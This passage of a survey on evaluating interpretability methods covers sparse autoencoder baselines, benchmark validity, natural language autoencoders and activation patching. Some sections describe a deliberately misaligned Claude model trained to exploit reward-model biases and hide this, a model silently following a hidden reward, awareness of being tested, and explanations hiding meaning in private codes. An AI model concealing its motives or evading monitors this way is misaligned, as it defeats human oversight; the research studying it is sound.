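Here zⱼ is the value of entry j, dⱼ is its direction, and mⱼ is 1 if the entry is swapped and 0 otherwise. The researchers train the list of ones and zeros, called a mask, to make the edit succeed.

That search makes the test easier to pass. About 160 entries are active for each city, so up to 320 can differ between two cities, which gives up to roughly 10⁹⁶ possible subsets to swap. A good score means that some subset of entries carries the country without the language, but it doesn't justify labeling any single entry "country".

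The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that baseline. The frozen encoder gets about two thirds of that gain and the frozen decoder only a quarter. Fixed random directions are therefore poor tools for editing, and only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE. In a later layer of Gemma and in a Llama model, trained and restricted SAEs all scored between 0.48 and 0.54, mainly because hardly any of the edits worked.

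The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because its entries can partly learn true features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out close matches but not partial ones. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, an entry can keep its required similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a true feature perpendicular to that direction. When the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, which allows only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These drops are small, so partial learning probably doesn't fully explain the scores.

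Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is a little generous. Their headline figures use whichever restricted version did best on each test. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs per version, the other comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. It would be fairer to say that trained SAEs are usually better, but by so little that a good score is weak evidence of having found the right features. The researchers call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the three restricted versions alongside it and report the gap on every test.

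### Checking the benchmarks against planted features

Planted features can show which tests to trust. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on data from SynthSAEBench with 16,384 known features, then checked whether each benchmark ranked the SAEs by how well they recovered those features. He also included a perfect SAE, built directly from the true feature directions.

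Probing tracked feature recovery reasonably well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of entries the probe could use. But it was poor at separating good SAEs from very good ones. When the probe could use 16 entries, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

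The spurious correlation removal benchmark did worse. It trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, removes the SAE entries most associated with the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the bias disappears. At its standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect SAE. When the benchmark removed 50 or more entries, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. On a real Gemma model, scores at the largest setting fell as the SAEs trained. Researchers who chose an SAE by this benchmark would have selected for something other than feature recovery.

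Chanin couldn't use planted features to check automated interpretability scores, which need readable text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model, because artificial activations have neither. The tests closest to what people want from an explanation are therefore the hardest to validate with this method.

### Networks that run a known program

Planting an algorithm in a working network avoids part of this problem. A tool called Tracr translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. A program might calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Since every step has a known location in the network, researchers can check whether a method for finding circuits returns the right one. But these networks differ greatly from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features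 are in superposition.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic versions by training ordinary-looking networks to imitate the translated ones. They trained each network to meet three requirements: it must give the right output; interchange interventions on a step of the program and on the matching part of the network must give the same output; and swapping a value in any part that has no role in the program must leave the output unchanged. An earlier training method lacked the last requirement, and parts outside the intended circuit influenced the output.

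The resulting collection has 86 small networks. On 16 of them, Gupta and colleagues compared five methods of finding circuits by how well they ranked true connections above false ones. The best were ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and a gradient-based method that averages over several intermediate points. A simpler gradient-based method did poorly. ACDC beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts, in about 74% of random pairings of their scores. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

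This ranking may not carry over to ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every swap. That would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage specific to this benchmark. The planted answer is also imperfect, because some parts outside the circuit affected the output when the researchers set them to zero instead of swapping their values. Each network also performs only one small task, unlike a language model, which performs many at once.

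Later projects have extended this approach. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more programs, because InterpBench has too few to train a circuit-finding model and test it on unseen cases. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies language models with planted quirks, and finds that how researchers train in a quirk strongly affects how easily interpretability methods detect it. It also shows that a null control can be hard to set. To estimate how many SAE features would look relevant by chance, the researchers searched for one quirk's features in models that had a different quirk. They had only seven control scores for each estimate, and some of the resulting thresholds were higher than all seven while others were lower than several.

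*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses the neurons of a five-layer language model as the reference answer. The model learns to write simple stories, and its design allows only a few neurons to be active at once, which pushes each neuron to specialise. The paper compares SAEs, which rebuild a layer's output, with transcoders, which learn to reproduce what the layer does to its input. The transcoders' directions were 52.6% closer to the model's neurons by cosine similarity, which suggests that it helps to train a dictionary on a network's computation and not just its activations. But the neurons were learned in training, not planted, and they count as the right answer partly because they score well on automated interpretability. This control therefore relies on one of the measures that the random networks called into question.

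## Experiments in which an explainer is trained against a measure

Researchers use automated interpretability scores to grade labels that a language model has already written. They can also train the explainer on such a score, so that it learns to write whatever scores well. The most prominent example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026 and uses in safety checks of new Claude models. Its score measures how well another network can rebuild an activation from the written explanation.

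### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and outputs an activation R(z). Training tries to make the following quantity small:

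loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The average covers many activations and the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them. Explained variance has the same meaning as for sparse autoencoders, with h̄ as the mean activation:

explained variance = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer has to learn by trial and error because its output is a string of separate words, which provides no useful gradient. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor's error determines the reward for each, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. This resembles repeatedly picking the best-scoring of several explanations, so the selection effects behind Goodhart's law should apply.

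Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. The method uses this measure because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the explanation can't be graded directly.

### Why the text stays readable

Nothing in the loss requires z to be in English, let alone true. The verbalizer could write in a private code, as long as the reconstructor could decode it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that explained variance can't rule this out. Suppose that the verbalizer swaps "trademark" and "copyright" everywhere in its explanations, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If σ stands for the swap, the reconstruction is

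R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

Explained variance is the same as before, but a person who reads the text literally now believes something false. The argument works for any reversible rewriting of the explanations, so no level of explained variance guarantees that the words mean what they seem to mean. It doesn't show that real NLAs have this problem, since good reconstruction and readable text could still occur together among the NLAs that training produces.

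Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed two additions to keep the text readable. When they started from plain copies of the language model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. Some early runs ended in garbled text even as explained variance rose. They therefore gave both networks a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This alone brought explained variance to about 0.3–0.4.

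The other addition is a penalty during the later reinforcement learning. It grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The final explanations still have the short paragraphs and bold headings of Claude's descriptions.

Claude wrote those descriptions from the text alone, without seeing the activations. An NLA's fluent style and its tendency to describe what a model is thinking about therefore come from another model's guesses, and would be present whether or not the explanations were accurate.

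To check for private codes, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly each time. Denamganaï tested one NLA's reconstructor on another's explanations. For an NLA trained on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did about as well as the original. For one trained on Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in some tests, which suggests that the explainer and its reconstructor had learned some conventions of their own.

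### More information, but many false details

The NLAs for three Claude models reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew what the explanation should reveal, such as properties of the input text. Scores on all five improved during training, though sometimes only a little, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a text classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests show that the explanations contain information, but not that anyone needs an NLA to get it.

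Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a later, more demanding test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The explanations revealed information that the model could not report when asked.

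Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method used to answer a maths problem. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer has limited space and gradually replaces information useful to an auditor with information useful to the reconstructor.

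The explanations often contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a Claude model split the explanations into claims and check each one against the input text. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for other details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for themes and repeated points rather than trusting single claims.

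Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and got a worse result. As explained variance rose, the share of the explanations that the source text contradicted or did not support rose by up to 11 percentage points. When they checked claims from the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% failed. The two teams used different models and judges, so the flat rate may still be right for Claude.

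Yet these explanations were useful. A language model that read only an explanation from one of the released NLAs could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples suggests why. The source text gives a musician's stage name and then his real name. The explanation contains several invented names, but it does convey that the text is giving someone's real name.

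### Starting from implausible text

If the warm start supplies the style of the explanations, it might supply much of the content too. Researchers in the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested this by changing what Claude wrote. They used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, with a fifth of the usual number of documents.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every description. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about 12% of the run. The reward should have this effect, because a sentence that appears in every explanation carries no information about which activation is being reconstructed. The researchers then had Claude weave fond metaphors about Carthage into the descriptions.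 These took longer to disappear, but after 200 steps only 0.6% of explanations mentioned the city.

They then asked Claude to write implausible descriptions. At the end of training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each was plausible given the text:

| Warm start | Explained variance after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
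|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses (control) | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuild activations about equally well, but one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training made the control's claims less plausible and the other NLA's claims slightly more plausible. Denamganaï cites the result as a real case of good reconstruction from text that would mislead a reader. The MATS researchers later started an NLA from attempts to quote the last 64 tokens of the text, and it reached 0.67.

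They propose two explanations. One is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Claude usually quoted the last word of a text correctly even when it invented everything else, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token affects the reconstruction far more than the other paragraphs. An NLA that started from this final paragraph alone reached 0.67, which supports this explanation.

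The other explanation is that the false claims carry information. Claude may tend to invent different things for different texts, and the reconstructor could learn which inventions go with which texts. If every text about exercise led to a false claim about a book on health, that claim would still help the reconstructor identify the activation.

Evidence from small artificial cases suggests that this can happen. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) trained small NLAs on template sentences, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer made false statements that the reconstructor depended on. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained on that verbalizer's output, the dependence largely disappeared for the false statements but not for the true ones, because the false statements had become a code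 specific to the original pair. The paraphrasing and swapping tests suggest that full-size NLAs are less prone to this, so the first explanation probably accounts for more of the MATS result.

In the MATS experiment, Claude compared each claim with the text, not with the network's computation. A claim that was wrong about the text could still be right about the network, for instance if the network had misread the text. This was probably true of few claims, since the false ones included basic errors such as describing a text about an exercise method as a text about a book. The more serious problem is that a claim can fit the text and still misdescribe what the network does with it, so even a plausibility of 100% would not have shown that the explanations were faithful.

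### Editing an explanation to change behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations by intervention as well as by reconstruction. They could do this because the reconstructor can turn any text into an activation, including text that a person has edited.

They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it normally completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout this explanation, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They then computed

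Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

and added this difference, scaled up or down, to the model's activation at the line break. With enough scaling, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other attempts produced muddled lines.

In another test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation, computed the difference as before and added it at the end of the formula. This made odd answers more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random direction. The result is better evidence than the rhyme test, where the edit introduced the word "mouse" and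 might simply have made that word more likely. The reward edit changed the choice between odd and even numbers without naming the answer.

Both results are fragile. The even-number behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. They also tried a more direct version of the rhyme test, replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text instead of adding a difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

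It is also unclear how much the edits show about the original explanations. The reconstructor is trained to turn text into activations, so the difference between its outputs for a text about mice and a text about rabbits should steer the model towards mice even if the original explanation was wrong. Comparison with a random direction doesn't test for this. A useful control would be to edit a claim known to be false and see whether steering works just as well.

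### Auditing a misaligned model

An explanation with many false details could still help an investigator who has other ways to check it. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the message hinted at it. This made the researchers suspect that the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

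For a more systematic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included fabricated documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent then investigated the model and succeeded if it worked out that the model's odd habits came from knowledge of documented flaws in reward models.

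According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Some explanations named the Oxford study, which is unlikely to have been a lucky guess.

The information may not have come from the activations, though. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on the fabricated documents, so it could have recalled the study from memory when an activation suggested something about recipes or rewards. The source may not matter to an auditor trying to uncover a hidden motive, but it does matter to anyone who treats the explanation as a reading of one activation. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from an NLA for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the link to reward models.

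### Identifying an activation and describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property, because it only requires an explanation to identify an activation, which means giving enough information to pick it out from others. The explanation does not have to characterise the activation by saying what it does in the network.

An explanation might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation. Altering the state could distinguish these versions, because they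 imply different effects.

Text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Sviatoslav Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* reports an earlier, independently developed method much like the NLA. Given a description and 1,000 candidate activations, the reconstructor chose the right one 95.7% of the time. But for a story where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description was of Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concludes that the matching test mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

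Denamganaï measured this gap in NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect and eight false versions that changed one or two details. Another language model, the judge, then had to pick out the true account. The score is the share of the false accounts that the true one outranks. Since a true account may look more convincing even without evidence, Denamganaï also measured a floor, which is the score when the judge sees evidence from the wrong conversation, and reported

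gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

Reading explanations for Qwen gave the judge a gain of 12%, which would mean a score of about 0.65 if the floor were 0.60, for instance. The gain was about 25% for Gemma, and 92–100% when the judge read the conversation itself. But when the false accounts came from other conversations, so the judge only had to identify the right one, the gain from the explanations for Qwen was 58–74%, depending on the method.

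These accounts all concern the content of the conversation. Denamganaï also tested a claim about the model's processing: whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. This was checked by running the model again without the hint. A simple probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had mattered, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers could infer little from them about its role. This is close to what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, although the test covered only one kind of fact in two fairly small models.

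*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by whether they help predict how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs did not improve on reading the transcript alone, and suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this, at least for hints, because it detected the information in activations whose explanations omitted it.

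The editing experiments are the best available reply to Šekrst and Geld. If changing "rewarded" to "penalized" changes the model's behaviour in the expected direction, at least some words about its situation affect what it does. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say that each edited word selects a different region of activation space, and that a false description that selected the same region would get just as high a reconstruction score. In their view, the evidence about the state's role came from steering the model and watching its output. They also offer a weaker reading of the reward experiment, in which the added difference may act like a sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The state would then have a causal link to the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

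The same objection applies to Anthropic's finding that the explanations mentioned testing for 26% of problems in a coding benchmark but for less than 1% of real conversations with users. The rate also changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic or steered the model towards or away from thinking it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represented artificial-sounding prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would behave in the same way. None of these checks distinguishes those possibilities from the explanation's claim that the model believes it is being tested.

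The argument, which the warm-start experiment illustrates well, shows that a reconstruction score can't establish that a description is true. It doesn't show that most descriptions of what a state does are false, and true claims might still help reconstruction more than false ones on average. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the text, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the difference was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, so the reconstructor may be responding to closeness in meaning rather than truth. They add that if training strongly favoured true claims, the rate of false ones should have fallen.

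### Changing the reward

An obvious remedy is to reward true claims directly. A July 2026 post, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, tried this on an NLA for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations had no support in the text. They still mattered to the reconstructor. Replacing them with others of the same kind lowered explained variance by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style around them lowered it by only 0.072. (Some of these replacements also changed the topic, as when "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment".)

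The post also reports a run with an added reward term for the share of names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 further steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417 while explained variance stayed at about 0.42, so the false names were not necessary for that level of reconstruction. However, the term counts only exact matches, so the verbalizer can earn the reward by using the right names in false statements.

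Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the fact-checker, so that the reward covered whole claims. When they applied the reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the explanations became vague. One explanation that had wrongly named particular universities now referred to an "academic event or presentation" that was "likely" in a "university setting". Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps made claims much more accurate without making them much vaguer, but the explanations mentioned artificially injected concepts less often.

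Dingeto tried to reward the verbalizer for claims that the reconstructor depended on. The reward went up, but a separate check found no more such claims than before. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that changed what the measure counted.

Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstruction score instead of adding to it. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right, and the explanation describes it only as horizontal. This rules out two directions, but left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is still zero and the verbalizer gets no extra reward. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the direction as right, and the verbalizer gets a reward for it. On three models, the share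 of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84% with the ordinary reward to 61–73%, while the explanations remained about as useful overall. Most claims still failed the check, as one might expect when the reward does not measure whether claims are true.

Dingeto instead trains the language model itself so that a simple probe can always read certain chosen facts from its activations. Researchers can then use the probe to check the verbalizer's explanations. On a small pretrained model, the probe separated true statements from lies well even after an adversary had edited the explanations to get a high reconstruction score. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, and it changes the model that researchers wanted to study.

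The rewards that check for truth compare claims with the input text, because researchers know the correct answers about the text. None of them rewards a correct account of what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld propose checking such accounts one at a time with the tools an NLA already provides. A researcher would edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support, and the researcher would mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. Šekrst and Geld would also print claims that identify a state separately from claims about its purpose, so that readers can see which the score supports.

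Few of the specific claims in an explanation may affect the reconstruction. Dingeto changed 1,517 such claims one at a time in explanations from Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher.

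## Testing explanations by changing the network

An intervention can refute an explanation that readers find convincing and that correctly predicts when a feature is active. A specific enough explanation implies what the network will output after a particular change, so a researcher can write down that prediction, make the change and run the network. If the output differs from the prediction, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

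Researchers have to make the prediction before they see the result, because people can explain almost any result afterward. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model correctly completed "36+59=" with 95. When the researchers suppressed its features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98. This could suggest that the model had added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

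Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a testable claim needs a stable part of the network to change, predictable effects from changing it, and clear criteria for success. They say many claims about features don't meet these requirements, because changing the feature affects several behaviours at once, or works on one input but not on a similar one. Other claims can be tested but fail the test. For example, GPT-4's neuron labels mostly did no better than chance at locating the neurons a model used for a concept.

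### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, researchers remove the contribution of a part of the network and measure how much worse the network does. The result depends on what replaces the part's activations. Researchers can set them to zero, to their average over many inputs, or to the values they take on a randomly chosen input, which is called resampling.

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, recommends resampling, which replaces a part's activations with its activations on another input. When researchers say that a part doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. Later layers may still rely on its activations staying in their usual range. Replacing them with zero or their average may take them outside that range, while resampling keeps them within it and only breaks the link to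 the current input.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates the difference between zeroing a module and resampling it with an imaginary network of three modules. Its training randomly switched modules off, so it learned to use the first two and fall back on the third whenever the second was off. Setting the second module to zero makes the third take over, and performance hardly changes, which suggests that the second module does nothing. Resampling the second module gives the network misleading information instead of none, so performance drops.

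Activation patching copies activations between runs on two chosen inputs. Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". Let d be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before it converts scores into probabilities. A researcher runs the second prompt, copies in one part's activation from the first, and calculates

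effect = (d after patching − d on second prompt) / (d on first prompt − d on second prompt)

Suppose d is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second, and patching one attention head raises it from −3 to 0. The effect is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so patching this head alone restores half of the difference. An effect of 1 would mean that patching restores the whole difference. The effect can also be negative or greater than 1.

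This measures sufficiency, or how far the part can bring back the original answer by itself. To measure necessity, the researcher copies in the other direction, from the second prompt into the first, and calculates how much of the difference disappears. If d falls from 3 to 2, the loss is 1/6, or about 0.17. The same head can therefore look important in one direction and minor in the other, depending on how it combines with other parts. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of combination as AND, OR and ADDER gates. For two parts that together account for the whole difference, patching one of them would give:

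| How the two parts combine | Share restored by one part | Share lost without one part |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the answer needs both | 0 | 1 |
| OR: either one is enough | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER: each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher who removed parts only one at a time would miss both inputs to an OR gate. The same could happen with the rain neuron from earlier if other neurons carry the same information. Patching also reveals only parts whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts about John and Mary call for a name, so the parts that detect this would show no effect.

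### The Dallas experiment

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used interventions to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

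They first built a more readable substitute for the model. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. They trained a dictionary of 30 million features, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the substitute uses these features in place of the MLP layers and copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It also adds a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations.

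With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. The researchers draw these effects as arrows in an attribution graph, remove the features and arrows that contribute little to the answer, and group related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group both promote "Austin". The graph also suggested that the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin as well as the two-step path through Texas.

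A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it on the original. They finalized the labels and groups before measuring any effects. To suppress a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal values.

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, features promoting capitals barely change, and the model names other state capitals |
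| Suppress "capital" | Features promoting capitals weaken and "Texas" features barely change |
| Suppress the features promoting capitals | The model no longer names a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, they took the California features from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and swapped them into the model's processing of the original sentence. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model named the capital of California. They made similar swaps with other places, and the features for places that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

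The swap is good evidence that the model's answer depends on a representation of the state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not by itself produce "Sacramento". The suppression tests show that the features for capitals also matter. This counts against the possibility that the California features promote "Sacramento" by association alone, without the model looking up a capital.

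We can be less certain that the original model follows the steps in the graph, because the features belong to the substitute. The substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt only because its corrections guarantee this. Without corrections, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the 18-layer model got wrong and those that were very easy for it. For Haiku, the features left a reconstruction error of about 22%.

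A substitute can also simplify the computation. On a prompt about Croatia and Denmark, a dictionary trained one layer at a time showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other over several layers. The cross-layer version compressed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, which hid this exchange. If the original model uses this exchange, the cross-layer version's simpler graph misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

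Some of the agreement between a graph and its tests is automatic. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. Like Ameisen and colleagues, they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so the reported effects are probably larger than those at a typical layer.

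Ameisen and colleagues ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating features in the original model. When the researchers made the same changes in the substitute and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby effects than for long chains of effects.

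Fixing the attention patterns leaves out another part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it doesn't show how the model found that word, which is the interesting part. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

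### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The Dallas graph explains one answer to one prompt, whereas a circuit is meant to explain a behaviour across many prompts. The sentence about John and Mary comes from a task called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs this task. For example, heads in one group promote the right name, while those in another suppress the wrong one.

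Their three criteria compare the circuit C with the whole model M. Let F be the average score difference between the right and wrong names when only the listed parts work normally and every other part is set to its average:

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- Minimality: for every part v of the circuit, there is some subset K such that F(C without K) changes substantially when v is removed too.

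Completeness can reveal backups missing from the circuit. Suppose two heads each copy the right name and the circuit includes only one. The circuit passes the faithfulness test, but if that head is removed from both the model and the circuit, the model still answers correctly and the circuit doesn't. Minimality allows other parts to be removed first because a backup may make no difference until the part it replaces is gone. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so testing every one is impractical. Wang and colleagues concluded that the criteria supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

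A faithful circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small chose the right name 79.7% of the time in one test, so a circuit that was always right would be a poor account of the model.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), point out that a faithfulness score means little without something to compare it with. They devised three strict statistical tests. In the first, the circuit and the full model must be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. In the second, researchers disable the circuit, and the remaining network's performance must be independent of the full model's. In the third, removing any connection from the circuit must matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate how much an irrelevant connection matters, they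 added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those paths.

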